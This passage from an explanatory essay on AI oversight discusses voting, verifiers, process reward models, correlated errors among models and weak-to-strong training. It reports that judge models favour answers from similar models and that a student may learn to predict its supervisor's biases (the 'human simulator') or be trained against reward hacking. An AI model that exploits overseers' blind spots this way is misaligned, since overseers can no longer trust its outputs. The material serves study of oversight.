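A verifier with access to the original material could catch inherited errors too. If it caught 80% of them, a g of 3 would fall to about 0.6, and the error would stop growing with depth. To stop the growth, a verifier has to catch more than 1 − 1/g of the errors, which is two-thirds when g is 3, ignoring any good answers it rejects. The system then has to find the subtask that went wrong and redo it, because a node that received a wrong answer from below will probably fail again if asked the same question.

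### Voting with unreliable parts

Another way to check an answer is to ask the question several times and compare the results. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied this for machines built from simple switches. Each switch has three inputs and fails with probability ε, and each input is wrong with probability η. If any wrong input can spoil the output, the chance of a wrong output is at most

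ε + 3η

This is the rule from the previous section with g = 3. But if the three inputs are independent copies of the same signal and the switch outputs the majority, it takes two wrong inputs to mislead it. The chance of a wrong output is then at most

ε + 3η²

If the switch fails 1% of the time and each input is wrong 10% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. More rounds of voting reduce the error rate to just over 1%, where it stays however many rounds follow.

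The error rate can't fall below 1% because the last switch can also fail. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) compares this to the question of who will watch the watchman, since the parts that take the vote are as unreliable as the parts they check. The same problem arises in a decomposition tree when a model decides which of the helpers' answers to accept. A simple program can count votes reliably, but only if the answers are in a form it can compare.

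Voting also works only if the parts are fairly reliable. Von Neumann showed that a majority vote cannot reduce errors if each switch fails one time in six or more, and the full construction in the lectures needed a failure rate below 0.73%. Evans and Schulman (2003) report in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* that Hajek and Weller later proved one in six is the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits with three-input parts. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to larger odd numbers of inputs, and the limit for five inputs is about 23%.

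The first construction was impractical because the number of parts tripled with each level. For a calculation 160 steps deep, von Neumann put the total at about 2 × 10^76 parts, somewhat more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe. A second design replaced every wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. About 20,000 wires per bundle were enough for the cases in the lectures, and much stricter requirements hardly changed this number.

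Christiano applied the idea to AI oversight in 2016 under the name *reliability amplification*. Iterated amplification builds each new system out of many calls to the previous one, so each round can multiply the chance of failure. Suppose each round combines ten calls, any failed call spoils the result, and a perfect majority vote is then taken among three copies of the combined system. If the original model fails 0.1% of the time, the combined system fails about 1% of the time, and voting reduces this to 0.03%. If the original model fails 1% of the time, the combined system fails about 10% of the time, and voting reduces this only to 2.8%. Repeated rounds therefore make the first system more reliable and the second less reliable.

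All this assumes that a model's chance of failing depends little on the question. If a model usually fails on certain questions, the majority vote will usually be wrong on them. Von Neumann made the same kind of assumption about switches and called it "unrealistic" because a real switch may fail more often on some inputs than on others.

### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate model call, which received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the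 next move and the new position.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other (*first-to-ahead-by-k*). If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

We can see why by swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead, which gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped sequence. Every sequence in which the right answer wins pairs with one in which it loses, so these are also the overall odds in favour of the right answer.

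At p = 0.9 and k = 6, the wrong answer wins about once in 531,000 steps, which leaves a 15% chance of getting through a million steps without a mistake. Raising k to 8 increases that chance to 98%, while the average number of votes per step rises only from 7.5 to 10. But if p is 0.4, voting lowers accuracy, to 23% with k = 3 and to 8% with k = 6.

Voting at each node should also work better than voting among complete runs. If any mistake spoils the verdict, most complete runs of the 121-question tree are wrong, so a vote among several of them would usually choose a wrong verdict. If the mistakes were independent, voting at each node with k = 2 would raise the chance of a correct verdict to about 99%, with roughly twice as many calls.

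For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and set k to 3. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using more than three million calls to the model. Choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

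The researchers also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words), although developers usually try to repair malformed answers. A wrong format often meant that the reasoning had gone wrong too, and answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. These answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding them mainly helped by removing some of the repeated mistakes, where the first two votes on a step were both wrong. If mistakes had been independent, this should have happened on only one or two steps in the whole run, but it happened on many more when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired malformed ones.

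One step took 18 votes. The model kept misreading which disks were on top, and its votes were split between the right answer and two wrong ones until the right one pulled ahead. Additional votes confirmed that the right answer was the most common, but if the model had usually made the same mistake on even one step, the run would probably have failed.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the prompt supplies the strategy and every step has exactly one right answer. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues let the model choose how to split each problem into subtasks. They used voting to select the splits and the ways of combining results, as well as the answers. With enough votes, the model solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

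### Steps the model usually gets wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested step-by-step voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. It starts with a row of n red checkers and n blue ones, with an empty cell between the two colours. The player has to swap the colours by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over one another. With 13 of each colour, the swap takes only 195 moves, and the prompt again gives the strategy.

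Voting still failed in Checkers Jumping. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few once n reached 12. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, also had steps with error rates above 50% at n = 15. Adding votes on these steps makes a wrong result more likely, and because each call receives only the current position, later calls cannot detect the mistake.

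The model usually picks the right move but makes a mistake when it writes out the new board, dropping or adding a checker in a long row of identical letters. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, rewording the question would fix a mistake that persists however many votes are taken.

Their own remedy is to have the model approach the difficult step from further back:

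1. The model predicts the next step many times (usually n times) in separate calls. If all the predictions agree, the system accepts the answer.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight steps in one go, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. The system discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made.
3. Each remaining sequence casts one vote on the disputed step, and the process repeats until one answer is three votes ahead.

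GPT-5.2 got one hard step right 50% of the time when it started from that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. The table shows how often each method solved the entire puzzle.

| Model | n | One call per step | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
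| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2's success rate goes from 20% to 100% to 0% to 96% as the puzzle gets longer. If small random errors were adding up, the rate would fall steadily. Success seems to depend on whether a puzzle of that size contains a step the model usually gets wrong. Lookahead was the best method in nine of the eleven rows, although at n = 14 plain voting was better for Qwen. The earlier starting position matters most. When Pushkin and Abbé used only sequences that began at the current position, o4-mini's success rate fell to 4% at n = 12 and to zero at n = 13.

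Lookahead starts only if the first votes disagree, so it can't catch a mistake the model makes every time. The first votes agreed on a wrong answer so often for GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen at n = 16 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first-stage votes to 70. Extra votes help only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 17 votes will all be wrong 42% of the time, and 70 votes about 3% of the time.

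Different models mostly had trouble with different steps, so asking more than one model might also help. The next section discusses how well this works when models share mistakes.

### Going back to the source

A research report doesn't have a correct next move, so checks on an evaluation tree have to use something else, most obviously the report itself. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers return to the book when judging a summary. The task at the root would then be to judge the summary against the whole book, with the lower summaries only as an aid. They thought this would be especially useful if the model could also answer the labeller's questions about the text.

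This could lower g, because a mistake from below would no longer pass upward automatically. Models can now read far more text at once than they could in 2021. However, labellers would look at the source only when the summaries seemed contradictory or confusing. The mistaken marriage proposal in the *Pride and Prejudice* summary, for example, would have given a labeller no reason to open the book.

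Checking some claims at random would avoid this. If 3 of the 20 claims in a summary are false, a labeller who checks 5 of them against the source has a 60% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one is false, the chance is 25%. Random checks therefore work well for estimating how reliable a helper is over many reports, but less well for confirming that a single report is accurate.

### Looking for missing questions

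Voting and source checks will not reveal a missing subtask, such as asking how a study recruited its participants. Leike and colleagues hoped a second agent would catch such omissions. That agent should probably see the original question and the list of subtasks before it sees any answers, because confident answers can make an incomplete list look complete.

Collecting every suggestion from several such agents and then deciding which ones matter is better than having the agents vote. Suppose five agents each have a 30% chance of noticing the missing question about recruitment. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 83% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 16% of the time. Deciding which suggestions matter should be easier than spotting an omission, because most reviewers can see that recruitment is important once somebody has asked about it.

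The drawback is that a longer list of questions creates more chances that a false alarm will cause a sound report to fail. If all five agents are copies of one model, they may well overlook the same things, so the true chance of finding the omission could be much closer to 30% than to 83%.

### Scoring each step

A developer can also train a model specifically to find mistakes. A *process reward model*, or step-level reward model, scores each step of an answer instead of only the final result. It could serve as the verifier at every node, so nobody would have to read all the steps.

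Researchers often test these models on ProcessBench, a set of worked solutions to math problems. The model must identify the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the main score (F1) is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy on solutions without one. A model that approves everything scores 0. The verifier in the worked example, which catches 80% of bad answers and accepts 95% of good ones, would score about 87 if it also identified the first wrong step in every bad answer it caught.

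Cheaply trained models fall far short of that. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a baseline model trained on Monte Carlo labels averaged 27.7 and scored only 17.9 on olympiad problems, though the paper's own method did better. Monte Carlo labels rate a step by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right final answer, so a wrong step can get a good rating if later steps repair it.

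*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low score for a model trained on automatically generated labels. The best overall result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had extensive additional step-by-step supervision. This is a problem for oversight because good step-level checks seem to need reliable labels for the steps, and the organization may not have anyone who can provide them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* avoids the need for labels by training the verifier to reproduce an existing language model's judgements, but the verifier could then copy that model's systematic errors.

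Steps outside mathematics are often neither right nor wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that use tools, therefore includes a neutral category. Neutral steps were the hardest for the tested models to judge, and the models often labelled them as good. In an evaluation tree, a verifier like this might give credit to a node that had checked nothing. Still, models that judged steps more accurately also tended to judge final results more accurately. When the researchers chose among several attempts at a task, they consistently got better results by filtering the attempts by outcome and then comparing their steps.

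### What checking costs

When errors are random, checking takes fairly little compute, even in very long tasks. At p = 0.9, a 95% chance of a perfect run requires k = 5 for a thousand steps and k = 8 for a million. Checking hard steps takes far more. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens per Checkers Jumping puzzle with one call per step, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with lookahead. At n = 17, GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million with lookahead, 74 times as many as with one call per step.

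Human time is a tighter limit. If a person spent five minutes checking each node in the tree of 121 questions, it would take about ten hours, and the organization might as well have that person read the report. So models have to do most of the checking, while people check either a sample or the nodes where the models disagree. Neither approach is likely to catch a rare mistake that all the models make.

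### When nobody knows the right answer

Voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for moves in a puzzle but hard for summaries, since two good summaries may not share a sentence. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If each copy of a model picks an answer at random, the copies will rarely agree, and counting votes won't reveal which answer is bad.

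One way round this is to have a model decide which answers are equivalent, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest. Christiano proposed having three agents discuss the question, each suggest an answer, and then vote on which suggestions were acceptable. Both methods need models that can recognise a good answer even if they wouldn't have written it themselves. Splitting the question further into yes-or-no questions makes votes easy to count, but it adds nodes and can lose information that matters only in context.

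It is also hard to tell whether the checks work. Meyerson and colleagues could measure p in advance because they knew the correct move at every step. Without correct answers, the organization can see only how often the helpers agree. With two possible answers, the votes split nine to one both on a question that helpers get right 90% of the time and on one that they get wrong 90% of the time.

The organization could plant mistakes in some reports and count how many the verifier catches. This would give a rough estimate of how often the verifier notices misread sample sizes and missing participants. But people can plant only the kinds of mistake they think of, and an organization that trusted long reference lists would be unlikely to test the verifier on an unsound report that has one.

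## What happens when both failures occur together?

In iterated amplification, the decomposition tree supervises the next model during distillation. If the tree makes a systematic mistake, the new model can learn it, and in the next round copies of that model answer the questions at every node.

### Two rounds with the same reviewer

Suppose the organization uses this procedure to judge research reports, and the human is the reviewer who trusts long reference lists. The reviewer starts by answering simple questions unaided. Many concern tables and calculations, and the reviewer gets those right. Others are about whether earlier research supports a claim, and the reviewer says yes whenever the claim has plenty of citations.

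In the first round, the habit does limited damage. Of 100 unsound reports with long reference lists, for example, 60 might contain a wrong table or calculation, and the tree rejects these because some node finds the flaw. In the other 40, the only flaw is that the cited studies don't support the conclusions, and the tree passes them.

Distillation then trains a model on the tree's answers. The model can learn that heavily cited claims are well supported, because the tree always answers that way. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model need not follow the tree's steps and may learn "heuristics that treat the problem holistically", which they count as an advantage because solving the pieces separately can be inefficient. But one such heuristic could be to trust a section with a long reference list, since most heavily cited reports passed in the first round. A model that judges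 a whole section at once therefore has some reason to rely on citations even when the flaw is in a table.

In the second round, the helpers are copies of this model, and the reviewer can ask them harder questions, such as whether section 4 is sound. The 40 reports still pass. Some of the other 60 may now pass too, because the helper judges the whole section in one step without checking the table separately. If the reviewer asks another copy to check that judgment, that copy will probably agree.

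Distillation could average out random errors in the tree's answers, which would make the new model more accurate than the tree. Christiano and colleagues saw no such gain, perhaps because their trees made few random errors. But distillation can also turn one round's random errors into the next round's systematic errors, because every copy of the new model shares its accidental mistakes.

### Shared errors in the tree of 121 questions

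A *shared error* is a mistake that several models, or several copies of one model, make on the same item. Voting among copies cannot remove it. Suppose each node in the tree of 121 questions errs 1% of the time, and 0.2 points of that is shared by all the copies the developer consults. Even if checking removed the other 0.8 points completely, the chance that every node is right would be

0.998^121 ≈ 78%

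With no checking, the chance was about 30%. For a 95% chance, the shared part would have to be about 0.04 points, or one mistake in 25.

This calculation assumes that the nodes fail independently, but one bias may affect many nodes at once. Suppose the shared errors occur only in one kind of report, which makes up 5% of the total, and that each node errs on 4% of those reports. Each node's average error rate is still 0.2%. The tree now gets every node right on the other 95% of reports and on fewer than 1% of the affected ones, so it succeeds about 95% of the time.

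For a single report picked at random, that is an improvement on 78%. But the failures now all fall on one kind of report, and the tree will almost always contain a mistake when it judges that kind. The next student can also learn this pattern much more easily than mistakes scattered over all reports.

Clustering of mistakes does more harm in a tree that can tolerate some mistakes. Taking the majority of three answers cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8% when the mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 10% when they always coincide. Such a tree can therefore filter out many independent mistakes as answers move upward and still pass on a shared bias without reducing it.

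Whether nodes fail together depends partly on how the developer runs them. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of benchmark questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such groups when one model's answers were drawn independently, but they appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Varying both across the tree takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. It would not help if the cause were in the material itself, such as a reference list that every helper can see.

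The figure of 0.2 points is only an illustration, and the real share could be much larger. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this share on questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. Fifteen open models answered 529 such questions, about 350 times each. In the median model, 91% of the variance in error came from error shared by all its answers to the same question. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Without the shared error, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so the copies came to agree without becoming more accurate.

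If 90% of the 1% error at each node were shared, removing all the rest would raise the tree's chance of success only from 30% to 33%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for most trees. The estimation questions were very hard for these models, which came within a factor of about three of the answer on only 12% to 34% of them. A share of variance is also not the same as a share of mistakes, and in the Towers of Hanoi runs, most mistakes varied between attempts.

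### Do different models make different mistakes?

The obvious remedy is to use different models at different nodes, or to have one model check another. How much this helps depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. That overlap is harder to measure than it seems, because two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they never get the same question wrong.

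Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average chance, across all questions, that the two models pick the same option when each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the agreement between two independent models that have the same accuracies and spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose each model gives the correct option an average probability of 80%, and every question has four options. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would make the same wrong choice about 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (75 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or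 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely.

CAPA fixes two problems with an older measure, error consistency. That measure counted two different wrong answers as agreement. It also used only each model's top choice, so two models that gave the same option probabilities of 49% and 51% could count as disagreeing.

Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

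Models are generous when they check the answers of similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade free-text answers without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B gave a small model from its own family 71% and a more capable Llama model 67%, although the two models' accuracies on the multiple-choice versions were 41% and 51%. The bias extended beyond model families. For every judge, similarity predicted higher scores even after accounting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

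Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate pairs shared more errors, even when the two models came from different companies.

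In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge both results. They argue that independent models will also agree more than their accuracies predict if some questions are harder than others. When they added question difficulty to the baseline, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

But the correction can hide real similarity. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which then seemed unrelated. The similarity reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the HELM data cannot settle the question, but that the larger set contains some real shared structure, which seems to follow the models' origins.

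If every available model fails on a question, that node of the decomposition tree fails, whether the cause is similar training or a misleading question. The dispute over the cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because a more varied set of models would help if the cause is similar training but might do little if the question is misleading.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer some hope that using more varied models can reduce shared errors. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and found more agreement than expected, even after allowing for how tempting each question's wrong answers are to other models. To predict which pairs would have the most excess agreement, they measured how much space a file-compression program could save by compressing two models' answers to unrelated prompts together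 rather than separately. The excess was 48% lower in the most different pairs on this measure than in the least different, at 0.086 compared with 0.167. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing.

Even so, a panel of models can provide far fewer independent votes than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and using the vendors' more expensive versions did not remove them.

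People seem to differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A second human reviewer who doesn't share the first one's faith in reference lists might therefore add more to a tree than several extra models.

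### Why a student gains from a different supervisor

Goel and colleagues also found that students improved less when they were more similar to their supervisors. For each of 15 language tasks, they trained three strong students, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on labels from four weaker supervisors. The similarity between supervisor and student before training had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's improvement.

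Much of that correlation comes from the gap in accuracy between student and supervisor. When a student starts far behind its supervisor, the two tend to disagree and the student has more to gain. After Goel and colleagues accounted for this gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. They have not shown that making a supervisor differ more from its student would cause the student to improve, because nobody yet knows how to do that without making the supervisor less capable.

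Their average accuracies suggest that a weak supervisor has more to teach than PGR implies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels is right | 89.2% |

From these averages, PGR is about 0.46. But the usual ceiling of 86.3% leaves out questions that only the supervisor gets right. On those questions, the student trained on weak labels was right 42% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge the supervisor passed on. Some of that accuracy may be luck, since two training runs of the same model will disagree on borderline questions and a yes-or-no question is easy to guess correctly. On questions where only the supervisor was wrong, the same student was right 72% of the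 time.

These results suggest that supervisors in iterated amplification may become less useful over successive rounds. The tree consists largely of copies of the current model, and the student often starts from that same model. Their blind spots will be similar, so the student can learn little about them from the tree.

### Training through intermediate models

Researchers can test repeated distillation without the tree by training a chain of students, each of which labels data for a somewhat larger one. Any mistake a student has copied can then pass to the next. Burns and colleagues tried this with two model sizes between the weakest supervisor and the largest student.

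The chain worked well in chess, where accuracy kept rising as students grew. With direct training, accuracy had stopped rising once the gap in size became large. The chain brought only small improvements in preliminary tests on the language datasets, and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues explain these results by how PGR changes with the size of the gap. In chess, PGR was much higher for small steps than for large ones, so several small steps beat one large one. In the other two settings, PGR stayed about the same or rose as the gap grew.

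A simple calculation suggests this explanation may be incomplete. Suppose three successively larger students would reach 60%, 70% and 80% if trained on correct labels, and the first supervisor is at 50%. If every step in the chain has a PGR of 0.4, the students reach 54%, 60.4% and 68.2%, for an overall PGR of 0.61. If every step has a PGR of 0.1, roughly the level in reward modelling, the last student reaches 55.6%, for an overall PGR of 0.19. So a chain should help somewhat even when PGR is the same for small and large steps.

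One possible reason it did not is that the later steps went worse than the first. An intermediate student copies some of its supervisor's mistakes into its own labels, and the next student may learn these more easily than the mistakes of a model trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues did not test this, and their preliminary experiments could have missed a small gain.

### How each approach could help the other

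Splitting hard items into subquestions can give a student better labels. In an earlier example, a supervisor was right on only 45% of hard items, and its student learned to get them wrong. Suppose the supervisor splits such an item into three questions, answers each correctly 95% of the time, and needs all three answers to be right. The combined label is correct 86% of the time. If the remaining errors are random, the student can average them out. At 95% accuracy per question, the combined label is correct more than half the time for up to 13 subquestions.

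This works only if the easier questions remove the pattern from the supervisor's mistakes. A supervisor that averages 95% accuracy could still get one kind of question wrong every time, as the reviewer does with citations.

A student that generalizes beyond its supervisor can make the tree smaller. If it can answer the questions one level above the leaves directly, the tree shrinks from 121 questions to 40. With a shared error of 0.2% per node, the chance that every node is right rises from 78% to 92%. However, these questions are harder to answer without splitting them, so the student may make more mistakes on them. The smaller tree is still better as long as the student's shared error on the 27 new leaves stays below about 0.8%.

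### Tests of combined methods

Nobody has yet tested the whole cycle on realistic tasks, but several experiments combine assisted judgement with weak-to-strong training. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters to train a student with 7 billion on science questions. An untrained copy of the student's base model helped the supervisor, either by supplying background knowledge or by arguing both sides of a debate.

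| How the supervisor labelled the data | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| After three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| With background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| With background knowledge, 11 runs pooled | 76.8% | 85.1% |

Background knowledge made the supervisor 7.3 points more accurate, but the student gained only 2.2. The student had probably been correcting many of those labels already, and the background came from the student's own base model, so little of it was new to the student. Pooling 11 runs added 0.3 points, or about six answers on a test of 2,000.

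Debate slightly lowered accuracy. The supervisor sometimes accepted a false answer after a debate but rejected it when asked directly. Sang and colleagues suspect that the long arguments confused such a small model. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got better results by training the supervisor to use the arguments. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels with the strong model's debate as context, then trained the strong model on the small model's labels. This improved alignment on the language datasets Burns and colleagues used. Combining several such supervisors helped further, especially with long arguments.

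Debate may also be most useful when the judge is weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on rewards from an AI judge, which was weakened by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when one debater argued, a second replied and the first answered back. This format also produced the most accurate trained model. With the normal judge, the extra reply made no difference in preliminary tests.

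Combining supervisors without giving them help has had smaller effects. Sang and colleagues trained 17 copies of a small GPT-2 model on different samples of the data and had them vote, which raised the supervisor's accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. The three students, from smallest to largest, gained 1.9, 1.2 and 0 points. Boosting, in which each new supervisor focuses on its predecessors' mistakes, did not reliably help. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined several weak models' predictions token by token and reports significant improvements, including on data unlike the training set.

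A more accurate combination sometimes produced a worse student. With a medium-sized GPT-2 supervisor, combining different layers of one model gave 71.9% accuracy, while combining seven separately trained models gave 71.4%. The separately trained models nevertheless produced better students, by 0.6 and 0.7 points. These differences are small, but Li and Cai would predict them, since in their theory a supervisor's value depends on which of its mistakes the student can learn.

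Their theory also shows that comparing supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not the error they all share. This shared error can change which weighting is best. For the linear students they study, the number of correct labels needed to choose a weighting grows with the number of supervisors rather than the complexity of the student, so a developer with five supervisors might need relatively few.

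## Which failure gets worse with scale?

"Scale" can mean four things here: a larger student, a wider gap between supervisor and student, more training on weak labels, or a larger decomposition tree. A new generation of models usually changes several of these at once, so it is easy to attribute a change in either failure to the wrong one. In the experiments so far, larger models have mostly shown less of both failures. More training on weak labels eventually makes copying worse, and larger trees tend to make compounding worse. It is less clear what effect a wider gap has, or whether larger students would still copy fewer errors if their supervisors were people.

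### Larger students and copying

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though all were trained to match the supervisor's labels without early stopping. One might expect the opposite, since a larger student can learn more complicated patterns and so could copy more of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

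Larger students agree with the supervisor's mistakes less often partly because they are more accurate in general. With only two possible answers, agreeing with a mistake means getting the question wrong, which larger models would do less often even if they had trained on correct labels. The result shows that larger students end up with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which is what a developer cares about most, but it doesn't show that they have a weaker tendency to imitate the supervisor.

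On the language datasets, PGR rose with the size of the student. In chess, for any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. In reward modelling it stayed at roughly 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

PGR can fall even if copying doesn't increase, because the ceiling rises with the size of the student. Suppose a chess supervisor finds the best move 40% of the time and its student 48%. If the student would have reached 60% with correct labels, PGR is 0.4. If a larger student also reaches 48% but would have reached 80% with correct labels, PGR is 0.2. The larger student is just as accurate, but it falls further short of what it could have achieved. In the actual chess experiments with the smallest supervisors, accuracy was nearly flat as students grew.

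Newer models don't show a single trend either. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students of several sizes on randomly chosen weak labels for multiple-choice questions. The supervisor was the smallest model in each family, with an accuracy of 52.6% for Qwen3 and 43.1% for OLMo2. The last two columns below give PGR, calculated from the accuracies they report, and the student's gain from training on weak labels as a share of its gain from training on correct labels.

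| Student | Untrained | Weak labels | Correct labels | PGR | Share of training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.96 | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 0.96 | 82% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.97 | 87% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.85 | 48% |
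| OLMo2, 13 billion | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 12% |

Size made little difference for the Qwen3 students. The larger OLMo2 student gained much less from the weak labels than the smaller one, but their PGRs were almost the same. PGR again obscures this difference because the larger student was already 30 points ahead of its supervisor before training on those labels. With modern students, a high PGR may therefore reflect pretraining more than how well the student resisted its supervisor's errors.

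### Why human supervisors could reverse the trend

Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text as current models do. A model like that, trained naively on human judgements, might simply answer as a person would. Theoretical work on oversight calls this failure the *human simulator*.

The warning matters because answering the question correctly and predicting the supervisor are separate abilities. When the supervisor is a small model, a larger student is clearly better at answering correctly but apparently no better at predicting the supervisor. A larger student is probably better at both if the supervisor is a person. Once predicting the supervisor is easy enough, training favours it over answering correctly, because it also matches the supervisor's wrong labels.

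A large enough student might already know that long reference lists impress people, and so need very few of the reviewer's verdicts to learn to copy that bias. The experiment in which the prompt revealed the supervisor's verdict, and PGR fell to about zero, is an extreme case of this. It shows that the mechanism is real, but not how large a student must be before it dominates with human supervisors.

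### A wider gap

The gap between student and supervisor can widen because the student gets larger or the supervisor gets smaller. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, making the supervisor smaller lowered PGR on both the language datasets and chess. Students overfitted to their supervisors' errors mainly when the gap was large.

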